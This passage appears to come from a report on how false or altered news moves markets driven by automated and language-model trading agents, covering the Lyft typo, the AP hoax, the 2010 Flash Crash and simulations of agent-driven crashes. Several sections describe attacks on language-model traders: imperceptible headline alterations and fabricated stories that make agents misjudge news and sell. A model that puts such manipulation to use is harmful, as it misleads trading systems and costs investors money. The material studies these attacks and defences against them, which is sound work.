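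About half of the jump then disappeared, according to CFO Dive, and the shares rose 35% the next day. The mistake therefore cannot account for the whole 67%, since Lyft had also reported strong results and a profit forecast up to 11% above what analysts expected. AP News' *Lyft shares rocket 62% over a typo in the company's earnings release* (2024) says the typo "appears" to have set off a buying frenzy among trading bots. This is plausible, because trading programs look for numbers in company releases, but it is an inference from the speed and size of the move, and people who believed the figure would have bought as well.

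Percentages and basis points are easy to confuse. Even CFO Dive's article on the error gives 50 basis points as ".05%" instead of 0.5%.

### A headline that several outlets repeated

On 7 April 2025, as new American tariffs pushed share prices down, posts on the social network X claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. The posts attributed this to Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, who had said on television only that the president would decide. The business channel CNBC put the claim on screen, and Reuters then reported it, citing CNBC. The S&P 500 rose by several per cent within minutes and lost the gain after the White House called the report false. Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries.

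This sequence could have happened without algorithms. Professional traders watch CNBC and Reuters all day, and many were waiting for this news. Programs that process Reuters headlines could have bought sooner than any person, and other programs would have followed the rising price, but we can't tell from the speed of the rise whether people or programs drove it. Of the four cases, this one most clearly shows the danger of treating the number of outlets as corroboration, because anyone who counted them would have found several and concluded that the story was well supported.

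### What errors in news analytics do to prices

Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015), in *First to “Read” the News*, found a way to measure how often errors by software move prices, and by how much, using thousands of articles. Single events can't show this. They studied RavenPack, a news analytics service that scores articles from the Dow Jones Newswire within about 300 milliseconds. One score rates an article's relevance to a company from 0 to 100. An article about a takeover scores about 20 for a bank that only advises on the deal, and RavenPack recommended that customers use only articles scoring at least 90.

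RavenPack later released better versions of its software and also ran them on its archive. This let the researchers find articles that the version in use at the time had labelled highly relevant but the newest version had not. If the newest version was right, as they assumed, RavenPack's customers had received false signals about accurate articles. The researchers' summary, *First to ‘read’ the news*, reports that the old and new versions disagreed on 24,963 articles, about 3% of the sample.

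In the first seconds, prices moved about as much after the wrongly labelled articles as after the relevant ones. The moves that followed the wrongly labelled articles began to reverse after 30 seconds, and most of the change was gone within two minutes. A quick human trader needs roughly 30 seconds to read an article and act, so programs probably traded on the label, and people who had read the text then traded the other way.

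The statistics support the first half of this explanation better than the second. The researchers used similar articles from before April 2009 as a comparison, because RavenPack had not yet begun selling its fast service and its labels could not have moved prices. The early price reaction followed the article's tone significantly more closely after the service started. The later reversal was about as large as the early reaction but was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

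The opposite error provides a cleaner test. Sometimes the old software had missed a relevant article. The researchers compared these articles with relevant ones that it had caught, using the measure

S = |R(−1, 5)| / (|R(−1, 5)| + |R(6, 120)|),

where R is the share's return between two times, in seconds from publication. If a share moves 0.2% in the first window and 0.6% in the second, S is 25%. On average S was 1.3 percentage points higher for the articles that RavenPack had caught, a difference of about 10% relative to the mean. Trading in the first five seconds also left those shares less liquid. The two groups of articles had similar effects on prices over two minutes, and before 2009 the speed of the reaction did not differ between them either, so the label itself very probably made the difference.

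Von Beschwitz and colleagues also found that traders relied on RavenPack more where it had a good record. When its past scores for an industry had been one standard deviation more informative, the effect of a new score in the first five seconds nearly doubled. This is sensible, but it means that a rare mistake by a reliable service will move prices more than a mistake by a poor one.

In the journal version, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2020) describe the distortions as small and quickly corrected. When software mislabels a true article, anyone who opens it can see the mistake within half a minute. But reading a false article may not reveal the error, so the correction has to come from another source. In the United Airlines case, the company's denial came 23 minutes after the first post.

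### Altered and invented news

Software can also go wrong because somebody has tampered with the text it reads. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, simulated a trading system that combined a price forecast with a language model's score for headlines about ten large American companies. It began with $1 million and traded from February 2024 to April 2025. With untampered headlines, it earned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% for a version that used only the price forecast.

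The researchers then altered the headlines about one company on one day, in ways that a human reader would not notice, and ran the whole 14 months again. They repeated this for every company and every day with suitable news, using two kinds of alteration:

| Effect of the alteration on the software | Share of headlines affected | Average change in the final return | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
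| It fails to connect the headline with the right company | 99% | −3.7 percentage points | −17.7 points |
| It judges good news to be bad | 66% | −3.2 percentage points | −17.7 points |

Both worst cases involve headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024 and would have left the owner with a return of about 1.5%. The paper's abstract calls these losses annual, but they are reductions in the cumulative return over 14 months.

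One day can matter this much because a changed decision leaves the system with different shares and a different amount of cash, which affects what it can buy on every later day. This also makes the result harder to interpret, because a harmless random change to one decision would alter later trades too. In the luckiest case, tampering raised the return by 4.6 points. A comparison with random changes would show how much of the average loss comes from the false information itself. Probably a good deal does, since 77% of the runs in which the software misjudged the tone ended with a lower return. But all the runs share the same 14 months of prices, so they are far from being thousands of independent tests.

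The owner might not notice such an attack. Rizvani and colleagues point out that the system usually stayed profitable, and an owner who saw a 16% return would not suspect an attack without knowing that 19% was possible. Monitoring profits would therefore miss the problem. Checking the input would work better, for example by comparing the text the program received with the text a reader sees on the screen.

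That check would do nothing against a fabricated story. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, an October 2026 study that used a simulator and historical prices, fabricated news misled a language-model trading agent in 62% of attempts on average. The study concludes that no filter on content alone can separate such stories from real ones, because the features that make them credible also occur in real news. A filter strict enough to stop the fakes would also stop much of the real news. The study therefore recommends that developers report how many attacks get through at a stated rate of false alarms on real news. It also recommends verifying where a story came from and limiting the position an agent can take based on it.

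In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that describes both checking a source and confirming its report with another source. They also gave three current language models a position to trade. All three sold the entire position after one fake headline, and again after the false press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes in 2000. Firms that trade real money may well have checks they do not publish, but Wang and Saxena say that builders copy the academic designs, and those copies could easily lack the same checks.

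### Checking who issued a report

Provenance means verifiable information about who issued a piece of data and whether anyone has altered it. The usual tool is a digital signature. Suppose Norvale, the invented pump maker, signs its quarterly report. Its software calculates a short code from the entire file, and changing even one digit in the file would change the code. The software then uses a secret key to turn the code into a signature. Anyone who has Norvale's public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

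The software still has to confirm that the key belongs to Norvale. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies a company worldwide, but it doesn't prove who sent a report, since a forger can copy it from a public database. A verifiable LEI, or vLEI, adds a chain of signed credentials. The foundation that runs the LEI system authorises certain issuers, an issuer vouches for Norvale, and Norvale vouches for its finance director's authority to sign. A trading firm's software can check every link automatically.

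Content credentials, a standard backed by Adobe, Microsoft and several camera makers and news organisations, do a similar job for media files. They attach a signed record of who made a picture or video and how it has been edited. But an editing program or website can strip the record out, so a missing record does not prove that a file is fake.

None of these tools is yet a normal part of the data that trading systems use, though some have spread further than others. The plain LEI is well established, with over two million codes issued, and companies listed in the European Union must include theirs in their tagged annual reports. The vLEI is still in early use, mainly in trials and by the foundation itself. Only some European countries require signatures on electronic accounts. In the United States, EDGAR checks the identity of the person who submits a filing, and readers rely on the SEC's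 website to assure them that the file is genuine. Content credentials have made the most progress with pictures and video, but a headline in a fast text feed generally arrives with only the feed provider's name.

Wider adoption of digital signatures would help with forgeries, such as the false press release about the French construction company Vinci in 2016. It would also have helped when the AP's Twitter account was hacked, provided the AP kept its signing key separate from its Twitter password. A trading firm can use a publisher's signature to detect changes made to a headline in transit, but not tampering by an editor before publication.

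A signature would not have caught the error in Lyft's release. The company itself issued the release with the extra zero, so every copy would have passed verification. A valid signature proves who issued a number but doesn't prove that the number is right. Signing might even make matters worse if developers treated signed data as safe and removed their other checks.

### Counting independent sources

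Corroboration tests whether the story is true, and a short calculation shows why it depends on independence. Odds of 9 to 1 mean that a story is nine times as likely to be true as false. When a source reports the story, the odds change by the rule

new odds = old odds × P(report if true) / P(report if false).

Suppose a story is as likely to be true as false, and a source is nine times as likely to report it if it is true than if it is false. The source's report raises the odds that the story is true from even to 9 to 1, a 90% chance. If a second source of the same quality confirms the story independently, the odds rise to 81 to 1, or almost 99%. But if the second source copied the first, it would have repeated the story whether or not it was true, so the odds stay at 9 to 1, however many other sources do the same.

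Many real cases lie in between. A second newsroom may make a phone call before repeating a rival's story, and the call sometimes exposes the error. If the newsroom repeats 80% of true stories and 40% of false ones, its report doubles the odds that the story is true to 18 to 1, still far below 81 to 1.

The starting odds also matter, because bombs rarely go off at the White House. If the odds against such a report being true were 10,000 to 1 before anyone published it, two independent sources of this quality would still leave them at about 123 to 1. People believed the AP's message because they reasonably assumed that the AP was far more than nine times as likely to report a real bombing as an imaginary one, but that assumption failed once someone else had the AP's password.

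A missing report can also be evidence. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that the false message never appeared on the AP's own news wire. Suppose the wire would have carried a real attack within the same minute 80% of the time. A minute without a report is then certain if the story is false and has a 20% chance if it is true, so it cuts the odds that the story is true from 9 to 1 to 1.8 to 1. A program could have checked the wire in milliseconds, but the result wouldn't have meant much until a minute had passed without a report.

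To apply the rule, a system has to trace each report to its origin and count the origins. Sometimes this is easy, as when Reuters named CNBC as its source for the tariff story. Similar wording and close publication times are also signs of copying, though two honest reporters at the same press conference will produce similar wording too. Some facts have no independent source. For example, only Lyft knew its forecast, so newspapers could only repeat it.

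### Testing whether a report is plausible

A plausibility test compares a report with data the system already has. The 2002 article about United gave the share price as 97 cents, but the shares were trading at about $12 when the article resurfaced. A program that compared prices in the text with current market prices would have found the contradiction immediately, even without a date on the page.

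Mistakes of scale often show up in the ratio between the reported figure and the expected one. Lyft's figure was ten times too large. A table in the wrong unit is off by a factor of a thousand, and a figure that ignores a share split is off by the split ratio, which was seven for Netflix. A program can hold back any figure close to one of these multiples of the forecast. This check needs a sensible forecast, and it will not catch a false figure that is close to the true one.

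The harder problem is that genuine surprises look much like errors. Suppose that of 10,000 earnings releases, 10 contain a large mistake and 200 contain real results that are just as startling. A test that stops 9 of the 10 mistakes and all 200 real surprises will raise 209 alarms, about 96% of them false. After missing a few profitable trades, a firm might understandably loosen such a test.

Here is how three kinds of check would probably have fared against the four false reports:

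| False report | Signature from the issuer | Independent second source | Plausibility test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United's bankruptcy, 2008 | Useful only if it included the original date | Yes; there was no new court filing | Yes; the 97-cent share price |
| White House explosions, 2013 | Yes, if the key was separate from the password | Yes; the AP's own wire was silent | Of little use; the event was unlikely but possible |
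| Lyft's margin, 2024 | No; the release was genuine | No; only Lyft knew the figure | Yes; ten times too large |
| Tariff pause, 2025 | Yes, if the system required a signed official statement | Yes, but only if it ignored copies | No; many people expected a pause |

The entry for tariffs under signatures overstates how useful signatures would be. A system that required a signed statement would also ignore most true political news, which reporters usually get from interviews and unnamed officials.

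### When it pays to wait

Most of these checks take time, which a data service can rarely spare. When the AP's message appeared, the clients of firms that scanned Twitter on behalf of traders often wanted speed above everything else, according to Carrier Management (2013).

A trading firm can work out roughly when to wait. Suppose that acting at once on a true report earns $10,000 and acting 30 seconds later earns $6,000. Acting on a false report loses $20,000, and the 30 seconds are enough to expose it. If p is the probability that the report is true, the expected profits are

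at once: 10,000p − 20,000(1 − p)

after 30 seconds: 6,000p.

At odds of 9 to 1, p is 0.9, so trading at once earns $7,000 on average and waiting earns $5,400. At 3 to 1, trading at once earns $2,500 on average and waiting earns $4,500, so waiting is better. The two are equal at 5 to 1, which is the loss from a false report ($20,000) divided by the profit lost by waiting on a true one ($4,000). A firm that can check in one second instead of thirty loses less profit by waiting, so it can check more often.

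A 30-second delay would not always be long enough. Traders apparently noticed RavenPack's errors in about that time, but Lyft's investors had to wait for the analysts' call. A delay is useful mainly because it gives the system time to check the report, for example by looking for a filing or a second source. A system that waited 30 seconds and then traded without checking would still sell United on the false report, though at a different price.

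The firm's $20,000 figure also leaves out losses to everyone else. When a firm sells on a false report, other investors may sell because the price is falling, and shareholders of airlines that nobody mentioned may also lose money. A firm that weighs its own profits correctly will therefore wait less often than would be best for the market as a whole.

As a compromise, a firm can base the size of an order on the strength of the evidence. It might sell 5% of a position on an unconfirmed headline and the rest once a second source confirms it. The firm then keeps part of the advantage of speed and limits how much it can lose on one false story. This works well for a single firm but protects the market as a whole less, because several hundred small orders sent on the same headline can move the price as far as one large order.

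## How automated traders amplify one another's actions

A price fall can set off a feedback loop whether it was caused by a false headline, a large order or real bad news. The best-documented case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which involved trading programs that followed fixed rules. The evidence for AI trading agents so far comes from tests and a simulation.

### A simple model of the feedback loop

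Suppose that a price falls by x per cent, and that every fall of 1% causes selling that takes off a further g per cent. The first fall then leads to a second one of gx, the second to a third of g²x, and so on. If g is below 1, the steps shrink and the total fall is

x + gx + g²x + … = x / (1 − g).

If g is 1 or more, each step is at least as large as the last, and the price does not settle by itself. The fall ends only when the sellers run out of shares, new buyers arrive or the exchange halts trading.

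g depends on how many shares the algorithms sell after a 1% fall and on how far each sale moves the price. Suppose they sell 40,000 shares after each 1% fall, and selling 100,000 shares lowers the price by 1%. Then g is 0.4. If market makers withdraw half of their bids, selling 50,000 shares lowers the price by 1%, and g rises to 0.8, although no algorithm has changed the way it sells.

| g | Where an initial fall of 2% ends |
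|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 2.9% |
| 0.8 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 20% |
| 1 or more | It does not settle by itself |

If a new group of sellers adds 0.1 to g, the fall grows only slightly if g was 0.2 before, but doubles if g was 0.8. A firm can't tell whether g is low or high by testing its own algorithm, because g depends mostly on other firms' algorithms. In the invented Norvale case, the first order lowered the price by 0.6% and the total fall reached 4%, which would require a g of 0.85.

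The model treats g as constant, although liquidity can change within seconds, and it does not predict how fast the price will fall. It also covers only sales that respond to the price. If a thousand programs sell because they all received the same headline, the price can crash even when g is zero.

### What happened on 6 May 2010

Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American futures and securities regulators, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to its summary, reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the main share indices were already more than 4% below the previous day's close that afternoon, then fell another 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly.

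*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account at length and analyzes every trade in E-mini futures, the market where the fall began. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into many small ones. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

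Selling in proportion to volume normally keeps a seller inconspicuous, since heavy trading tends to mean there are plenty of buyers, but volume was a bad guide that afternoon. FIA, the futures industry's trade body, reports that E-mini volume between 2:30 and 3:00 was ten times the average, so a program that took 9% of it could sell ten times as fast as on an ordinary afternoon. A person who saw the price dropping could have slowed down, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that the same seller had carried out an earlier sale partly by hand.

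Some of the volume came from high-frequency traders repeatedly trading the same contracts with one another. FOW quotes official figures for the 14 seconds from 2:45:13. These traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts in that time, about 49% of all trading, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Under the 9% rule, 27,000 contracts of volume allow the sale of about 2,400 more. The volume figure the program used therefore made the market look able to absorb thousands of contracts, although the high-frequency traders had taken on almost none.

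These traders had little capacity to absorb the selling. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by their trading over the previous three days and identified 16 high-frequency traders and a larger group of slower market makers. The first group never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total on any of the four days, and the second never held more than 1,500, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. Other traders absorbed much of the selling by buying futures, and they probably sold shares at the same time, which carried the fall into the stock market. According to FOW, the futures and a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 both fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44.

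By 2:45:28, the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. If a sale's effect on the price is inversely proportional to the number of contracts in these offers, each contract sold would then have moved the price about a hundred times as far as in the morning. In the simple model, that would push almost any g above 1.

At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not match them until an auction set a new opening price. According to CME Group, trading resumed at about 1,056.50 index points and the price rose to 1,097 in the next three minutes, a gain of nearly 4%. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to supply liquidity. The company has an interest in crediting its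 own safeguard, but the timing supports the claim. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* says the whole sale took about 20 minutes. Since the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, it must have sold more than half its order during the recovery.

The pause did not cover individual shares, and many of them kept falling. According to WatersTechnology, trading firms' own safety thresholds shut off their programs, which removed more buyers, and firms that normally fill private investors' orders themselves sent them to the exchanges instead. Many of these were stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price has fallen to a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. Some sellers got a penny per share, because the only bids left were placeholders that market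 makers never expected anyone to accept. By 3:08, most prices were back near their earlier level.

### Disputes over the cause

People have disagreed most about the role of high-frequency traders. To test whether they behaved unusually, Kirilenko and colleagues estimated the following equation for each second of trading, first for high-frequency traders and then for market makers:

Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + β₀Δpₜ + β₁Δpₜ₋₁ + … + β₂₀Δpₜ₋₂₀ + εₜ.

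Here yₜ is the number of contracts the group holds, Δyₜ is the change in that number, and Δpₜ is the change in price. The coefficient β₀ shows whether the group buys or sells as the price moves. For market makers, β₀ was negative on the days before the crash, so they bought as the price fell, which cushions the fall. For high-frequency traders it was positive, so they tended to sell in the same second that the price fell.

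This relationship changed for market makers during the crash but not for high-frequency traders, who apparently traded on 6 May as they did every day. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of everyone else. A defender could argue that the 16 accounts had no duty to buy and could not have absorbed the sale anyway. Both views can be true, because trading that does no harm on a calm day can deepen a fall when few buyers are left. The equation can't establish how much these traders contributed, because it shows that holdings and prices moved together but not which moved the other.

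The sell program's share of the blame is also disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Nanex, a market data company, which claims that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them. If so, it did not push the price down as directly as the official account suggests. In contrast, they cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which sell at whatever price is available. Menkveld and Yueshen also argue that the usual link between the prices of the futures and the matching fund may have broken down. Another group of researchers found that trading was abnormally one-sided hours before the crash, so the market may have been fragile before the program sold anything.

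In 2015, American prosecutors charged another suspect, the London trader Navinder Sarao, with placing large E-mini orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. His conviction establishes that he manipulated the market, but not how much of the fall on 6 May he caused.

Chilton (2010) said in *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, that "there was no one culprit", which seems right. Most plausibly, a very large sale started the fall in an already unsettled market, and the reactions of other programs turned it into a crash. The official account and the academic paper agree on most of this, but they are not independent, because the regulators based part of their account of the futures market on an early version of the paper.

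### Fifteen designs for trading agents

The owners of the trading programs of 2010 could write down the programs' rules in a sentence, but nobody writes a rule for when a language model will sell, so its selling behavior has to be measured. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that the danger depends less on how capable the models are than on how firms connect and govern them, though the paper is mainly conceptual. Wang and Saxena quantify part of this question.

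They began with 127 academic papers and kept the 15 that described a trading agent in enough detail to assess. Two reviewers rated each design on four aspects of robustness: whether it gives early warning of a crash, reacts quickly, limits its losses and recovers afterwards. They also rated five aspects of security, such as protection against planted instructions. A design could get no, partial or full credit.

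Of the 60 robustness ratings, 39 were no credit and none were full credit. Twelve of the 15 designs got no credit for quick reaction. The other three got partial credit for features such as volatility alerts, but none of the papers describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, took more than 240 seconds per decision in its fastest configuration. Security ratings were slightly better, with full credit in 9 of 75, but all nine went to designs that lacked the feature an attacker would use. A rating of no credit means that the paper does not describe the control, and a working system built on the design may still have it.

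Wang and Saxena audited the seven designs with published code to see whether the programs matched the papers. A language model searched each set of files three times and had to cite the relevant lines, and a separate reading of those lines resolved its disagreements. Its ratings matched the paper-based ones in 39 of 63 cases. The code was rated higher in 21 cases, often only because none of the seven programs can send an order to a broker, which makes them harder to misuse. It was rated lower in the other three, all involving QuantAgent, whose published code lacks the risk monitor and stop-loss described in its paper. The model had been given the paper-based ratings beforehand, which may have biased its own ratings towards them.

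None of the seven programs enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. A research program that cannot trade has little need for either. But if someone connects the program to a brokerage account, it can trade without these limits unless they add them or the broker imposes its own.

### How three language models responded to headlines

Wang and Saxena next tested three current models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 108 invented market situations, three times each. In each one, the model held 300 shares and had to answer with one order to buy, sell or hold. The situations combined nine recent price changes, from −6% to +6%, with three companies and two positions, in which the shares were either just bought or already down 3%. Half of the situations included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

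| | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells after the SEC headline | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Response to price changes alone | Never trades | Sells after large falls if already in loss (89% of cases at −6%) | Often buys after a fall, but sometimes sells if already in loss |

When the models sold on the headline, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. DeepSeek and Luna also usually sold when the news was a lowered forecast or the chief executive's resignation. Selling on such news can be reasonable, and many people would do it. The models could not look for a second source during the test, so it measures how they act when they have to answer at once.

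The models differed more clearly on real hoaxes, though all three sold on the Emulex press release. On the hacked AP message about the White House, DeepSeek sold in 99% of cases and Gemini in 96%, but Luna almost always held, usually on the grounds that the report needed confirmation. The researchers had replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President" in that message. When they restored the name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, mostly because it recognised the 2013 hoax. Testing a model on famous hoaxes word for word can therefore make it look more careful than it would be with a new hoax.

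### Four hundred agents in one market

The simulated market trades one share, worth $100, for one hour. Each second the price changes by

Δp = λF + noise,

where F is the number of shares bought minus the number sold. The price impact λ starts at $0.0004 per share and can rise fivefold when prices have been volatile, which imitates the thinning order book of 2010. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar by which the price is below $100. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds, though not all at the same moment. It buys or sells with the probabilities measured for one of the three models, and if it sells, it sells everything in one order.

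If someone sells steadily, the price falls until the value traders are buying just as fast, so the fall in dollars is roughly the number of shares sold per second divided by 80. A sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes is 200 a second and should lower the price by $2.50. The simulation gives 2.6%. A larger sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes should take off $9.17, and the simulation gives 9.2%. Wang and Saxena used this larger sale as their equivalent of the 2010 crash and then added agents:

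| Agents in the market | Deepest fall | g needed to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 0 |
| 400 Luna | 9.2% | 0 |
| 400 Gemini | 10.8% | 0.15 |
| 200 DeepSeek | 13.8% | 0.33 |
| 400 DeepSeek | 17.3% | 0.47 |
| 800 DeepSeek | 23.7% | 0.61 |
| 400 DeepSeek, deciding every 60 seconds | 35.9% | 0.74 |

The last column is an illustration and not part of the study. It comes from setting x / (1 − g) equal to the deepened fall and solving for g, so for 400 DeepSeek agents g is 1 − 9.2/17.3, or about 0.47. The simulation does not contain a constant g. With the smaller sale, the same 400 agents deepened the fall from 2.6% to 6.7%, which needs a g of 0.61, whereas a g of 0.47 would have given only 4.9%. Amplification was probably weaker in the larger crash because each agent can sell its 300 shares only once, while the value traders buy more the further the price drops.

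The agents' owners bore much of the loss. In the larger crash, 400 DeepSeek agents sold 66% of their investors' shares at least 5% below value, and the investors ended up 6.9% behind people who had kept their shares. Faster decisions made the crash worse because the agents sold more shares before the value traders could absorb the earlier sales.

The fake headline lowered the price by only 0.1% without agents, but with 400 agents of any of the three models, the average deepest fall was about 9.6%. Luna's agents caused as large a fall as the others even though they ignore prices, so this crash depends on many agents receiving the same report and selling within the same four minutes, rather than on the feedback loop. With DeepSeek, the market fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% of runs with 200 and all runs with 300 or more.

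### How much depends on the assumptions

Order size and liquidity both matter near the threshold. By the division above, 400 agents selling evenly after the headline would lower the price by about 5.8%, well short of 9.6%. Large single orders presumably account for the rest, since an order for 300 shares moves the price by 12 cents in a calm market and 60 cents when λ has risen fivefold. When agents split each sale into four orders, or when liquidity did not fall, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, but 400 still did in every run.

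The timing of the agents' decisions matters more. Every agent has the same decision cycle, based on the measured speed of one program. When Wang and Saxena instead gave each agent its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, although 600 did so in 97%. Varied cycles are probably more realistic, since real agents run on different software and schedules.

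In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 simulated agents to cause a crash, a number Wang and Saxena compare with 1% of the agent accounts at Robinhood. This comparison makes the danger look closer than it is, because each simulated agent holds $30,000 of shares, while Robinhood's agent accounts held roughly $1,000 on average in July. Together, the 1,500 agents hold $45 million, nearly half of all the money in those accounts at the time, and all of it would have to be in the same share.

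The comparison with 2010 is also loose. The sudden part of that fall was 5–6%, according to the official summary, while the simulated fall of 9.2% is close to the whole day's decline. The real fall already included the reactions of automated traders, whereas the simulated one comes from a single seller. The simulation therefore doesn't show that language models would have doubled the Flash Crash.

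Some simplifications make the simulated market safer than a real one. Its value traders always know what the share is worth and never stop buying, whereas most buyers withdrew in 2010. But the simulated market is also more dangerous because it has no market makers, no traders who compare prices across markets and nobody who checks the headline. Wang and Saxena say that a simulator calibrated to a particular stock's order book would give better numbers. Until someone builds one, the study gives good evidence that the mechanism can work but little evidence of how likely such a crash is.

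### Controls outside the model

Wang and Saxena then added three controls that work without asking the language model. A fast stop freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. Hard limits cap each agent's position and stop it from trading once it has lost 3%. Corroboration prevents an agent from acting on a headline until a second source confirms it. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the average deepest falls were:

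| Controls | Fake headline | Smaller sale | 2010-sized sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast stop | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Corroboration does not help with the two large sales, because the agents in those cases react to prices, which are real. It also has to work nearly every time. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, as could happen if a second outlet copied the first, the headline still caused a crash in 88% of runs. Hard limits are less effective against the headline because the agents sell before they have lost anything.

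The pause that American exchanges apply to single stocks did not start in any of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because its trigger depends on the average price over the previous five minutes, and that average fell along with the price. In the 2010-sized crash, trading paused about twice per run, and the price fell 12.9% instead of 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. The pause helped, but less than the controls on the agents themselves.

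The fast stop sometimes halted the agents even in a calm hour, because their own trades could trip it. It did so 0.6 times on average for the DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times for the Gemini agents. Real prices jump more often than the smooth random noise in the simulation, so a real system would probably need a looser threshold. When the researchers combined a looser threshold with the hard limits, every fall still stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the level without agents.

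The effect of a limit depended heavily on what happened when an agent reached it. The hard limits in the table only stop the agent from trading. When Wang and Saxena replaced them with a stop-loss that sold the agent's shares at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past their own 3% limit, and those agents' sales pushed the next group past theirs, as in the simple model when g is above 1. The fast stop could not prevent this in the 2010-sized crash because the stop-loss orders bypassed it.

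## When systems built on similar models act alike

In each of Wang and Saxena's simulated headline crashes, the agents used the same model and received the same headline, so either the model or the headline could explain why they sold together. The distinction matters because each cause needs a different remedy.

Suppose ten firms sell Norvale's shares after its earnings release. They may all have bought the same data feed, which gave them $0.42 to compare with the forecast. With this common input, even ten different trading programs would have made the same mistake. Or each firm may have collected the release itself and given it to a language model that misread the fourth paragraph. If the firms use similar models, the models can all misread it in the same way, and a better data feed wouldn't prevent the error. The third possibility is learned coordination. Programs that trade against one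 another every day and adjust to their profits can settle into a pattern that is profitable for all of them, although nobody designed it.

### How many independent judgements a crowd contains

Averaging many estimates works because the errors partly cancel out. If n estimates each have an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between their errors is r, the variance of their average is

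(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

A smaller number of independent estimates would give the same variance. That effective number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) traces the formula to work on surveys by the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/r and then stops rising:

| r | 3 judgements | 10 judgements | 1,000 judgements |
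|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found that ten language-model forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Solving the formula for the correlation, r, gives (10/1.4 − 1)/9, or about 0.68. The study's headline correlation of 0.70 gives 1.38 independent forecasters, and the correlation of 0.68 from a separate set of runs gives 1.42.

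This result comes from a narrow test. The ten forecasters were copies of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and they bet on questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. None of the questions was about future events, and r measures only whether the copies got the same questions wrong. Adding copies did not improve accuracy. Groups of 5 to 40 got 66% to 70% of answers right, and a single copy got 70%.

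Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. In one model family, this stage raised r from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The larger version's accuracy also rose from 68% to 78%, so developers have a good reason to keep the stage.

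Models from different companies can also make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 real forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation overstates how similar the models' reasoning is, however, because of how Spiro measures error. He defines it as the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), so a surprising outcome gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

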